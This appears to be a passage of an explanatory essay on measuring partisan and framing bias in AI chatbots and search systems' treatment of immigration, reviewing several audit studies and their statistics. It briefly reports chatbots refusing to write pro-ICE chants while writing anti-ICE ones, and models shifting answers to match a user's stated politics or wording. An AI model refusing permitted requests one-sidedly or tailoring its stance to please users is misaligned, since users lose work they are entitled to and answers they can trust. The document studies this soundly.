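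The researchers used immigration as the topic for checking the judge's labels. Two people and GPT-4o scored 150 immigration articles, all written by one model, and agreed almost perfectly (kappa was 0.98 for the articles' overall lean). However, the judge's instructions list a human label for the article among its inputs, which would inflate the agreement if the judge saw it. The rates of changed quotations combine all 31 topics, so we can't tell whether quotations were changed more or less often than average in the immigration articles.

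When a language model rewrites texts, it can also change the stance of one side's texts more often than the other's. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compares the stance of human-written texts before and after a model rewrote them. In one set of results on abortion, 16.64% of the texts against it were in favour after rewriting, while 1.69% of those in favour were against it. An immigration audit could use the same design to compare how often a model turns threat frames into victim frames with how often it does the reverse.

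### When the source already leans

Researchers can measure what a model changed by comparing its output with the source text, but the source may itself be slanted. AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of news outlets, examined headlines on the homepages of 16 outlets over 14 days. It found that right-leaning outlets typically covered immigration in relation to crime, and left-leaning ones in relation to the abuse of immigrants. A model that faithfully summarises either kind of coverage will reproduce its frames. In the Springfield study, the partisanship of the generated headlines correlated at 0.758 with that of the originals. Raman and colleagues therefore warn that an original headline is not a neutral standard, and that moving away from it can be an improvement.

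In the invented example below, two models each write headlines for the same 100 articles.

| | Threat frame | Victim frame |
|---|---|---|
| Original headlines | 70 | 30 |
| Model A | 70 | 30 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 |

Model A has changed nothing, so its readers see more than twice as many threat frames as victim frames. Model B's headlines look balanced, but it has removed 20 threat frames that the editors chose. An auditor checking whether a model distorts its sources would criticise B, while one checking what readers see would be more concerned about A. A report that gives both the original counts and the changes lets readers check either.

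Taking equal numbers of articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets helps, but it doesn't guarantee an equal mix of frames, because the mix can also depend on when the articles were published. The preprint *Issue Attention, Media Narratives, and Immigration Shocks* presents a model of political communication in which sympathetic coverage dominates just after a sudden change in immigration and threat-focused coverage later replaces it. A sample from a single week could therefore come almost entirely from one phase.

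The text given to the model should not include the outlet's name. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models are biased towards the known leanings of outlets, and examines how this affects tasks such as news summarization. If the name is included, an auditor can't tell whether the model responded to the article or to the outlet's reputation.

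A summary's wording is easier to compare with its source than its overall frame is. An AllSides analysis found that the *Washington Examiner* and *The Post Millennial*, both right-leaning, used both *undocumented* and *illegal*, but used *illegal* far more. An auditor can count how often a model's summaries replace each word with the other and compare the two rates without deciding which word is neutral.

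## Immigration passages in a search benchmark

A model that summarises an article works from a source that someone else chose. Many chatbots also find their own sources by searching the web, and answer from the passages they retrieve. If most of those passages present immigrants as lawbreakers, the answer may too, even if the model adds nothing of its own.

Masud, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *How Information Retrieval Systems Construct and Amplify Immigration Narratives*, applied frame analysis to this search step. The four researchers work at universities in Toronto and Dhaka, and the European Conference on Information Retrieval lists their paper for 31 March (*IR-for-Good Paper Session III*, 2026). They studied MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset for training and testing search programs. It contains about a million questions that people typed into Bing and 8.8 million passages from web pages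 (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016, *MS MARCO*).

### From a million questions to 14,645 passages

The researchers narrowed this material down as follows:

1. They searched the questions for words from migration research, which gave 13,144 candidates.
2. Two language models, Llama 4 Scout and Phi-3, removed irrelevant questions. The researchers tuned the instructions over three rounds, checking 300 questions by hand in each. They then removed questions about historical events, such as the Chinese Exclusion Act, and 1,142 questions remained.
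3. For each question, BM25 retrieved 1,000 passages. BM25 is an older search method that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.
4. A neural network called the BGE reranker put those 1,000 passages in a new order, based on how well each one seemed to answer the question.
5. The researchers kept the top ten passages from each order, or 14,645 different passages in all.
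6. Llama 4 Scout, in a compressed version that runs on a local computer, labelled the frames in every passage.

Each question could belong to several categories. Half of the questions (570) were about visas and applications, 294 about law, and 70 about policy. Only 79 were about "vulnerable populations", the category most likely to include refugees, so the results mainly describe immigration in general.

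The model labelled 12,618 passages, or 86%, as neutral. Masud and colleagues find this unsurprising, since most of the people asking wanted practical information.

### Ten frames, eight of them negative

The codebook has ten frames besides the neutral label. Grouped by subject, they look like this:

| Subject | Negative frames | Positive frames |
|---|---|---|
| Law and borders | Security and criminality threat; illegality essentialism; restrictionism | Equal citizens and anti-xenophobia |
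| Economy | Economic and resource threat; labour commodification | None |
| Culture, ethnicity and religion | Cultural threat; racial, ethnic or religious stereotypes | None |
| Humanity | Dehumanizing metaphors | Suffering victims |

A passage could have several negative labels but only one positive label, and it could not have both kinds. The researchers wanted a clean comparison between the two sides, but under this rule a passage with both positive and negative framing had to be labeled as one or the other. One passage in their sample expressed sympathy for immigrants and also encouraged people to report illegal ones. The model labeled it positive, but the person who checked it thought a negative label could also fit.

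The missing positive frames matter more than the eight negative ones, which don't by themselves make the negative total too high because a passage with three negative labels still counts as one anti-immigrant passage. The codebook has a frame for immigrants who cost taxpayers money but no obvious place for a passage about immigrants who pay taxes or start companies, although Benson found his hero worker frame in about a quarter of American news stories. The model would probably have to call such a passage neutral or force it into "equal citizens".

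The codebook also builds a political position into its labels. Its restrictionism frame covers passages that advocate coercive border enforcement, and every such passage counts as anti-immigrant. Many Republicans would object that they favour immigration but want people to come legally. An auditor who used this codebook on chatbots would have to score a model that gave the standard Republican argument as hostile to immigrants. The example for labour commodification, "Employers can specify how long they plan to employ the 457 visa holder", states a visa rule and contains no political argument.

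There is a reasonable case for a codebook with more negative frames than positive ones. Masud and colleagues wanted to find portrayals that harm a vulnerable group, which does not require equal numbers of each. They combined frames from earlier migration research and revised the list over three rounds of labelling and checking. If people have more ways of attacking immigrants than of praising them, an accurate list will contain more negative frames. The codebook is better suited to finding harmful portrayals than to testing for partisan asymmetry, which requires a matching frame on each side of every subject.

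### What reranking changed

The main result compares the top ten passages in the two orders:

| | BM25 | After BGE reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-immigrant | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| Positive | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Neutral | About 43% | About 43% |

The ratio of anti-immigrant to positive passages rose from 2.9 to 3.8. The difference between the two orders is statistically significant (p = 0.0003) in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares them question by question. The flaws in the codebook affect this comparison less than the totals, because the same labels apply to both orders. If the negative category is too broad, it inflates the negative count in the BM25 order too.

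But each column adds up to only about 50%, even though every passage had to be neutral, positive or negative. The researchers most likely divided by the passages from both orders combined, which would halve every figure. Doubling the figures gives 86% neutral, which matches the share among all 14,645 passages. It also gives a rise in anti-immigrant passages from 10.4% to 11.4%, which fits the paper's statement that the increase in the top five and top ten was about 0.9 to 1.0 percentage points.

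Reranking adds only a small number of anti-immigrant passages. Each search shows ten passages, so the increase is one passage for every ten searches using the doubled figures, or one for every 20 using the printed figures.

The correction also weakens a second finding. Masud and colleagues report that hostile passages are concentrated at the very top of the rankings, because they made up 10.5% of BM25's top three passages and 11.7% of the reranker's, compared with 5.2% and 5.7% of the top ten. The corrected shares for the top ten are 10.4% and 11.4%, so there is almost no concentration.

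The percentages by subject can't be shares of all the top ten passages for each subject, and the paper doesn't state what base they use. It gives an anti-immigrant share of 58.6% for legal questions under BM25. Legal questions were 26% of the total, so if 58.6% of their top ten passages were hostile, they alone would make 15% of all top ten passages hostile. That is more than the overall figure, even after doubling. Some of the largest changes also rest on very few questions. The share rose from 14.7% to 30.8% for healthcare, which had 15 questions, and fell from 51.9% to 36.5% for race, ethnicity and religion, which had 14.

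### Two fairness scores

The researchers also used two scores that give more weight to passages near the top. One of them, NFaiRR, comes from work on gender by Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*. In its original form, a neutral passage scores 1 and a completely one-sided passage scores 0. The scores are then weighted by position and compared with the best possible order:

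NFaiRR = sum of (neutrality × weight) in the actual order ÷ the same sum in the best order

The weight at position *i* is 1 ÷ log₂(1 + *i*), so first place counts 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. The ten weights add up to 4.54. If the passage in first place is one-sided, the other nine are neutral, and the best order would have ten neutral passages, the score is 3.54 ÷ 4.54, or 0.78.

Masud and colleagues report 0.123 for BM25 and 0.098 after reranking. These values are far too low for lists in which 86% of the passages are neutral, so the researchers must have calculated the score differently, perhaps by excluding neutral passages. The drop may still be real, but its size is hard to interpret.

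The other score, ARaB, rose from 0.039 to 0.396, which the paper describes as roughly ten times higher. That increase can sound dramatic because the starting score was close to zero. The paper defines ARaB as the average difference in rank between anti-immigrant and positive passages, and by that definition the gap after reranking is less than half a position.

### Is legal vocabulary hostile?

Illegality essentialism was the most common frame, with 1,012 passages, followed by the security and criminality threat, with 172. The codebook describes illegality essentialism as framing "citizenship as legal purity and exclusion" and gives the example "Lawmakers might deny [citizenship] to children born in the U.S. to illegal immigrants."

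That sentence reports a proposal without blaming immigrants for anything, and someone who opposed the proposal could have written it. The term *illegal immigrants* leans Republican, but someone reading as literally as Mendelsohn and colleagues' coders did would probably not find a threat frame here.

*Illegal* appeared in 1,893 passages, and at least 881 of them did not get the label, so the model did not simply search for the word. The paper doesn't report how often the person checking this frame accepted the label, so we can't tell how many of the 1,012 labeled passages are hostile and how many only use legal terms.

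Whether the illegality passages count as negative could change the main conclusion about which frames dominate. The two orders together had about 3.3 anti-immigrant passages for each positive one. If the same ratio holds among the 2,027 passages that were not neutral, about 1,560 were negative and 470 positive. Removing the 1,012 illegality passages would leave about 540 negative ones, assuming none of those removed had a second negative label. Negative and positive frames would then be almost equally common.

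The best argument for counting the vocabulary is that word choice can influence opinion. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, use the two phrases in their title as an example of terms that refer to the same people but carry different associations. In 2013, the Associated Press (AP), which supplies many American newspapers with articles, stopped using *illegal immigrant*. Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, found that support for restrictive immigration policies then fell more in places whose newspapers relied more on the AP.

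According to the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023), one standard deviation more reliance on the AP lowered support for increasing border security by 0.8 percentage points, a small effect equal to about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. The effect may also have spread, since *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes* (2026) found that attitudes improved in places with many Facebook connections to the areas most affected by the ban.

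The same case also shows why an auditor should give the term and the frame separate labels. When the AP dropped *illegal immigrant*, the general slant and sentiment of its immigration coverage did not change. "The bill would let illegal immigrants apply for driving licences" uses the contested term but makes no hostile claim. A passage can also be hostile without the term, as in "Newcomers are bleeding taxpayers dry."

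### What 30 correct labels can prove

Two people checked a sample of the model's labels. They accepted all 30 neutral labels, 45 of 56 positive ones (80%) and 71 of 86 negative ones (about 83%). They saw the model's labels and had the same instructions as the model, so they were more likely to agree with it than if they had coded the passages from scratch.

The two checkers also divided the frames. One checked the neutral label, both positive frames and three negative frames, while the other checked the remaining five negative frames. No passage had two human coders, so nobody can calculate Krippendorff's alpha. If one checker was stricter, that would look like a difference in accuracy between frames.

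A perfect score on 30 neutral labels sounds reassuring, but a sample this small can easily miss errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 30 correct labels in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time follows from a formula that Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give for medical trials without any harmful events:

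upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 30, the upper limit on the error rate is 9.5%. That allows for up to about 1,200 mistakes among the 12,618 passages labelled neutral, and the model gave only 2,027 passages any other label. If all 1,200 mislabelled passages were really positive, positive passages would outnumber negative ones. The sample gives no sign of this extreme case but doesn't rule it out.

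| Neutral labels checked, all correct | Highest plausible error rate | Possible mistakes among 12,618 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 1,200 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 370 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 125 |

One person could check 300 passages in a few days at most, but would still miss the gaps in the codebook. If the codebook has no frame for immigrants who start companies, a person who follows it may agree that a passage about them is neutral.

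Masud and colleagues acknowledge that their validation was limited and call for larger samples and a measure of agreement between coders. They say the check covered 100 examples, although the counts above add up to 172. They also note that they tested only one lightweight reranker and that a model trained on enough human-labelled passages might label frames more consistently.

### From the benchmark to a chatbot

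The study uses the April 2018 version of MS MARCO, so the passages date from Donald Trump's first term or earlier. They often mention Trump, who appears in about a quarter of those with the illegality frame. A chatbot that searches the web in 2026 will find different pages.

A reranker may also favour hostile passages because they match the question better. Any working search program will return passages about illegal immigration when someone asks about the penalties for it. Masud and colleagues didn't measure whether the passages that moved up were more relevant, so either a bias in the reranker or a better match could explain their result.

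Webson and colleagues' experiment suggests that it is hard to remove partisan slant from search results without making them less relevant. They trained a ranking program on MS MARCO and used it to search partisan news articles. For right-leaning queries, 57% of the results came from right-leaning outlets. After the researchers removed partisan associations from the program's representation of words, the results were almost perfectly balanced. But in a small test of ten queries, the share of relevant articles among the first ten results fell from 78% to 37%.

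BM25 is not a neutral baseline either. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested it and five neural search models on about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from the left and the right. All six favoured articles that shared the query's political lean. When paired queries had the same story and frame, the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning queries was about twice as large for BM25 as for the four open-weight neural models.

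Anyone auditing a chatbot that searches the web should save the passages it retrieves and code them with the same codebook as its answers. If eight of ten passages use a threat frame and the answer does too, the frame more likely came from the search step. If only two passages use it and the answer still does, the model probably gave those two extra weight or added the frame itself.

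## Chatbot audits that score stance or compare paired answers

Most political audits of chatbots look only at the finished answer, whether or not it came from a web search, and usually record just its stance. The simplest give the chatbot a political quiz, as Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* did with seven chatbots. Quizzes can't detect frames, because a model that ticks "agree" under "Our country should take fewer refugees" hasn't described refugees. Newer audits ask for whole texts, which do contain frames, but most still reduce each text to a stance score.

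### Two and a half million writing requests

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, built their test from requests that people had really made to chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about". Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". This gives 3,916 × 212 × 3, or about 2.49 million prompts. (The researchers call the three wordings "framings", but they are versions of the request and not frames in the answer.)

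The researchers used 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers per prompt from eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which newer models have since replaced. A judge model then gave each answer one of six labels: only for, mostly for, neutral or balanced, mostly against, only against, or refusal. On 500 answers that people had labelled, the judge's average F1 score was 0.77. The score rose to 0.88 when they merged "only" with "mostly", and the judge almost never confused support with opposition. The labels are therefore fairly reliable for the direction of an answer's stance, but less so for its strength.

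To look for partisan bias, the researchers compared the models with American voters on 20 issues. The voters' views came from iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. Both voters and models got a position between −1 and 1:

position = share in favour − share against

On the death penalty, Democratic voters were almost evenly split (−0.04), while the models clearly opposed it (−0.47 to −0.51). On average across all 20 issues, the models were about 0.3 from Democratic voters and about 0.8 from Republican voters. They were closer to the Democrats on all but three issues. The volunteers may not be typical of their parties, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

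A position near zero means that voters disagree with one another, but for a model it can mean either that every answer is balanced or that half the answers are for and half against.

Röttger and colleagues discuss same-sex marriage and the death penalty individually, but not immigration. A Swedish adaptation of their test covers immigration in much more detail.

### Fourteen Swedish proposals on migration

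Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models shortly before Sweden's September 2026 parliamentary election. They took most of their 107 proposals from online questionnaires that match voters with parties. They combined the proposals with Swedish translations of 77 of the IssueBench templates and with the three wordings. The models produced 146,350 usable texts from 148,302 requests.

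Fourteen proposals concern migration and citizenship. Only one mentions asylum seekers ("Sweden's intake of asylum seekers should be minimal"), and none uses the word *refugee*. The others cover topics such as language tests, labour immigration, residence permits and deportation.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned the IssueBench labels. The researchers converted these to numbers, from +2 for a text that only supports the proposal to −2 for one that only opposes it, and averaged them after leaving out refusals. xAI's Grok 4.3 differed most from the others on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants. Of its 77 texts, 43 only supported the proposal, 12 mostly supported it, 14 were neutral, five opposed it and three were refusals. The five opposing texts add up to −8, so the score is

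(43 × 2 + 12 × 1 − 8) ÷ 74 = 1.22

Grok also supported other restrictions more strongly than the other models did:

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Immigrants must meet requirements to get welfare | +1.57 | +0.71 |
| People with dual citizenship can be deported | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Foreign nationals are deported immediately, even for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |

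On the last three proposals, the other models also favoured restriction. This seems odd for chatbots that other audits place on the left, but the prompts may explain it. The researchers' example of a neutral request is to write an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already asks for one side. Under the neutral wording, no model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals, not even those to leave the EU or NATO. The scores probably reflect compliance with the request as well as political leaning.

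This matters because 11 of the 14 migration proposals are restrictive, so a model that agreed with everything would look tough on migrants. Grok was also the most agreeable model overall, with mostly one-sided support on 50 proposals, compared with 21 for Claude.

But agreeableness can't explain all of Grok's results. It opposed introducing a third legal gender, which the other models supported on average, and strongly supported repealing Sweden's gender recognition law. Both positions are conservative, although Grok had to reject one proposal and accept the other to take them. Grok's scores also had the lowest average correlation with the other models' scores (0.63). If it had only agreed more with everything, it would still have ranked the proposals in much the same order as the others. Comparing the models on the three generous migration proposals, such as increasing labour immigration,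 would be a direct check for migration. If Grok is conservative on migration, it should score lower than the others on those proposals.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models usually place themselves in the middle of Swedish politics. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six, although none of the differences in distance between parties was statistically significant. Closeness to a party may partly reflect how mildly the party answered the questionnaire, because each party's answer counts as 1 or 2 points for or against, never zero. A model that wrote only neutral texts would therefore be closest to whichever party most often answered "agree" or "disagree" instead of "completely agree" or "completely disagree". If a party gave 50 mild answers and 47 strong ones, its distance from such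 a model would be (50 × 1 + 47 × 2) ÷ 97, or 1.48, the same as the distance reported between Claude and the Social Democrats.

The accuracy of the judge's labels is also uncertain, because the researchers have prepared 540 texts for human coding but not finished the check.

Even with perfect stance labels, we would learn little about how the models describe migrants, since a text that scores +2 on requiring staff to report undocumented migrants could use a threat frame, a victim frame or neither. Bruinsma and colleagues score only stance, though they point out that a text supporting stricter penalties can emphasise victims, public order, state authority or inequality.

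### Letting readers judge the slant

Political scientists Andrew Hall, Justin Grimmer and Sean Westwood, from Stanford and Dartmouth, asked ordinary readers to judge the answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 judgments without knowing which model had written which answer.

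*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Democratic and Republican readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Readers found OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least. The topics included birthright citizenship, the right of children born in the United States to be citizens regardless of their parents' status.

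Readers can notice frames that a stance score doesn't measure. An Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers judged the answer left-leaning. They may have reacted to its stance, to what it left out, or to both. An answer on birthright citizenship might likewise seem left-leaning because it defends the policy or because it dwells on children who would lose their rights. Researchers could separate these explanations by coding the frames and comparing readers' judgments of answers that share a stance but use different frames.

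When the researchers told the models to be neutral, readers saw less bias and trusted the answers more. These answers more often contained words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides". Hall warns that what people perceive as neutral may be factually wrong, and that some facts and principles should outweigh perceptions of slant. For example, some readers might see the statement that the Refugee Convention forbids returning refugees to serious danger as left-leaning, but it accurately describes the treaty.

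### One side or both?

In mid-2026, the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided, with only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the full figures for the other five:

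| Chatbot | Only left | Only right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions. If there were 30, Claude and Grok differ by one answer in the first column.

Mediaite describes Grok and Gemini as by far the most balanced chatbots. Gemini usually gave both sides in the same answer, while Grok gave only one side in 73% of its answers, and its left-leaning and right-leaning answers nearly cancelled out in the total. Someone who asks Grok a single question about refugees will probably get only one side.

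The Decoder mentions questions about taxes, healthcare, the death penalty, trans rights and military conquest. It also objects that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple, because some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

Another problem with the sorting is that it records whether an answer includes an argument from each side, but not how those arguments describe refugees. For example, an answer might say that supporters of a higher refugee limit feel sorry for refugees, while opponents worry about rapists and terrorists. That answer includes both sides, but it describes the threat far more vividly than the suffering.

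### Asking for each side in turn

Paired designs instead test whether a model treats two matching requests equally. An auditor might ask for an essay in favour of admitting more refugees and, in a separate conversation, for one in favour of admitting fewer. The auditor then checks whether the model refuses only one request, adds more caveats to one essay or argues one case less well.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a test of this kind for political even-handedness. Mediaite reports that a company spokesman told the *Post* that Anthropic tests extensively for bias before every launch. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still favour one side when the user doesn't ask for either. The 43% of Claude's answers that had only left-leaning arguments are therefore compatible with a good result on such a test.

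In IssueBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts on request for 79% of the issues and consistently negative ones for 93%. It was harder to steer against its default stance. The more one-sidedly positive its texts on an issue were when the prompt was neutral, the less often it wrote purely negative ones on request.

A reporter's informal test shows how refusals can carry frames. Gizmodo's *I Asked AI to Create a Pro-ICE Chant* reports that ChatGPT and Claude wrote protest chants against ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, but refused to write any in support. Claude used a victim frame to explain its refusal, saying that such slogans could contribute to harm against "vulnerable communities, including families and children" who might face separation or deportation. An audit that leaves refusals out of its position scores, as the Swedish study does, would miss this frame.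 One reporter's conversations can't show how often this happens, and later versions of the chatbots may respond differently.

Answers to matching requests are harder to judge for frames than for refusals. An essay for admitting more refugees will naturally use victim frames. An essay for admitting fewer could use threat frames, or it could rely on legal or practical arguments that don't describe refugees as dangerous. If a model writes vividly about suffering in the first essay but avoids threat frames in the second, someone who wants both sides to get their most persuasive case would probably call it biased. Someone who thinks threat frames harm refugees might see the difference as proper caution. An auditor needs to choose a standard before scoring the essays, because a judge model will otherwise apply its own.

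### Swapping the countries

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by swapping only the names of two countries in an otherwise identical request. Its scenarios describe invented violations of international law, such as war crimes or genocide. Country A attacks country B in one version and the roles are reversed in the other, while the year, the places and all other facts stay the same.

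The models had to classify the act in law, rate its severity, defend the attacker and defend the target. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the two answers on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What differs between the answers |
|---|---|
| Framing | Loaded or neutral language |
| Severity | How serious the harm appears |
| Argumentation | The depth of the reasoning |
| Normative reasoning | The legal standards applied |
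| Attribution | Who bears responsibility |

Each dimension gets 0 points for no inconsistency and up to 3 for a significant one, so a pair can score from 0 to 15. If a model refuses for only one of the two countries, that counts as unequal treatment.

The study covers 5,600 prompt pairs and seven open-weight models. Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the researchers also used fictional countries and real ones without recent conflicts as controls:

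unequal treatment = average score for countries in conflict or tension − average score for the controls

All seven models scored higher on countries in conflict or tension than on the controls, with gaps ranging from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. Qwen's average for the countries in conflict or tension was 4.96, so its average for the controls must have been 2.85. More than half of its apparent bias therefore also appeared where there was no political conflict. Without controls, an auditor would have greatly overestimated the effect of the countries' identities.

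The differences linked to the countries appeared mostly in framing and attribution. Differences in argumentation were common even for the controls. This suggests that an audit that checks only argument quality could miss the more political part of the difference.

The main results held up when a second judge model scored the pairs, and hiding the countries' names from the judges changed the scores only slightly. Two people scored 50 pairs and agreed reasonably well with the main judge.

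The scenarios are about states at war rather than refugees, but a refugee audit could use the same design. An auditor could describe a town that has housed 200 refugees, ask for a report to the council, and change only the refugees' nationality from Ukrainian to Syrian. Refugees from a fictional country could serve as a control. The requests should avoid questions about legal rights, because the correct answers could differ in countries that give Ukrainians a separate status.

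The auditor would also need a broader definition of framing. Abboud and colleagues cite Entman, but their judge looks for loaded language, which is only one way to frame an issue. "The town housed 200 Syrians after bombing destroyed their homes" and "The town housed 200 Syrians and cut its library budget" both use plain words, but the first presents the Syrians as victims and the second suggests that they cost too much. A judge that looked only for loaded words could give both sentences the same rating.

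### Neutrality as federal policy

In July 2025, the US government's "woke AI" executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025). The order did not require neutrality from chatbots sold to the public. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* pointed out that the policy initially came without guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias.

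Which models count as neutral could depend on the measure. Gemini would do well on a test of whether answers contain both sides. A test of frames might rank the models differently, because an answer can balance the arguments over a policy without balancing its descriptions of people.

### Two balanced answers about asylum seekers

Suppose someone asks two chatbots to discuss the Swedish proposal that the intake of asylum seekers should be minimal. Here are two invented answers.

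- Answer A: "Opinions differ. Supporters say that asylum seekers already spend years in overcrowded housing, and that new arrivals would make their lives even harder. Opponents say that a minimal intake would leave families trapped in war zones."
- Answer B: "Opinions differ. Supporters say that asylum seekers bring gang crime into Swedish suburbs. Opponents say that a minimal intake would drive these people underground, where the police could not keep watch on them."

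Each answer gives one argument for the proposal and one against, and neither draws a conclusion.

| Measure | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| IssueBench label | Neutral or balanced | Neutral or balanced |
| Swedish stance score | 0 | 0 |
| Frame in the argument for a minimal intake | Victim | Threat |
| Frame in the argument against it | Victim | Threat |

Readers of Answer A have to decide which policy would spare asylum seekers more suffering, while readers of Answer B have to decide which would better protect Sweden from asylum seekers.

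## How the user's wording and politics change the answer

Auditors usually send every chatbot the same questions and tell it nothing about the person asking. Among real users, one may ask about "undocumented migrants", another may ask about "illegal immigrants", and a third may mention being conservative. Such cues can change the answer. Fortune (2025) reported that, in an MIT study of the 2024 US election season, statements such as "I am a Democrat" tended to sway models' responses.

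Adapting to the user is a partisan asymmetry only if the model shifts its answers further for liberals than for conservatives, or the reverse.

### Three ways to signal a side

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Their dataset, POLI-SHIFT, signals the user's politics in three ways. On immigration, the signals look like this:

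| Signal | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | "Undocumented migrants" | "Illegal immigrants" |
| Premise | Immigrants contribute to economic growth | Immigrants put pressure on public services |
| Stated ideology | The user is liberal | The user is conservative |

In the tests of terminology and premises, the models either rated a statement on a five-point agreement scale or wrote an answer of up to 50 words. Three judge models scored each written answer on the same scale, and the researchers used the middle score. In the test of stated ideology, the models read a short biography of the user and then answered multiple-choice questions from national election surveys. The 2,700 biographies varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education.

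On every topic, a higher score means more support for what the researchers call the pro side, which on immigration is the side favourable to immigrants. The effect of a signal is a simple difference:

effect = average score with pro-side signal − average score with anti-side signal

Across all ten models, terminology changed answers by an average of 0.74 points and premises by 1.14. The user's stated ideology also had a large effect, with the gap between answers to liberals and answers to conservatives ranging from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects.

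Changing only the terminology reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of question pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. The researchers tested the closed models with reasoning switched off, so the results may not hold when it is on.

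### Why the immigration effect may be misleadingly small

Immigration had the smallest terminology effect of the ten topics, at 0.33 points in multiple choice, 0.23 in written answers and 0.28 overall. The effect for the war in Gaza was about four times as large.

The terms may explain part of the difference. In one pair about Ukraine, "Russia's unprovoked invasion" becomes "Russia's special military operation", which changes the tone and also removes an accusation. "Undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" refer to the same people, so swapping them gives a model less reason to change its answer about the policy.

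However, these scores measure stance, and a model can keep its stance while changing its frame. Suppose two users ask whether people without legal status should get driving licences. Here are two invented answers.

- To the user who wrote "undocumented migrants": "Yes. Without a licence they can lose their jobs, and their children go hungry."
- To the user who wrote "illegal immigrants": "Yes. They cause accidents on our roads, and licensing would let the police keep track of them."

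The users' choice of terms has no effect on the stance of the answers, but the first user reads about victims and the second about a threat. An auditor would have to code the frames in both sets of answers to find out how often the framing differs in this way.

### When the question supplies the frame

A question's premise can contain a frame. POLI-SHIFT pairs the prompt "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" with one about how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in public benefits. In Benson's terms, the first contains the jobs threat frame, and the second comes close to the hero worker frame.

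In both prompts, the user presents something as true and asks the model to explain it. A model that simply does so will appear to have changed sides. The average effect of premises on written answers was correspondingly large, from 0.70 points for GPT-6 Luna to 2.21 for Mistral Large.

The multiple-choice version has a different problem. The researchers reverse the score for anti-side statements by subtracting it from 6, so that disagreeing with them counts as support for the pro side. Imagine a model that strongly agrees that immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive (5) and mildly disagrees that immigration takes jobs (2). The effect is

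5 − (6 − 2) = 1

This model has favoured immigrants both times and hasn't adapted to anyone. It only feels more strongly about one statement than about the other.

The open-weight models' actual averages were 4.29 for pro-side statements and 2.47 for anti-side ones, which gives 4.29 − (6 − 2.47), or 0.76. Agreement with both sets of statements would be a clearer sign of adaptation. This occurred in about 20% of the combinations of model, topic and country, and those combinations accounted for 38% of the effect. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore describe the multiple-choice result as a difference in agreement, not a change in policy position.

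For a refugee audit, coders should record whether the user or the model introduced a frame, as well as whether the answer endorses it.

### Do models move further to one side?

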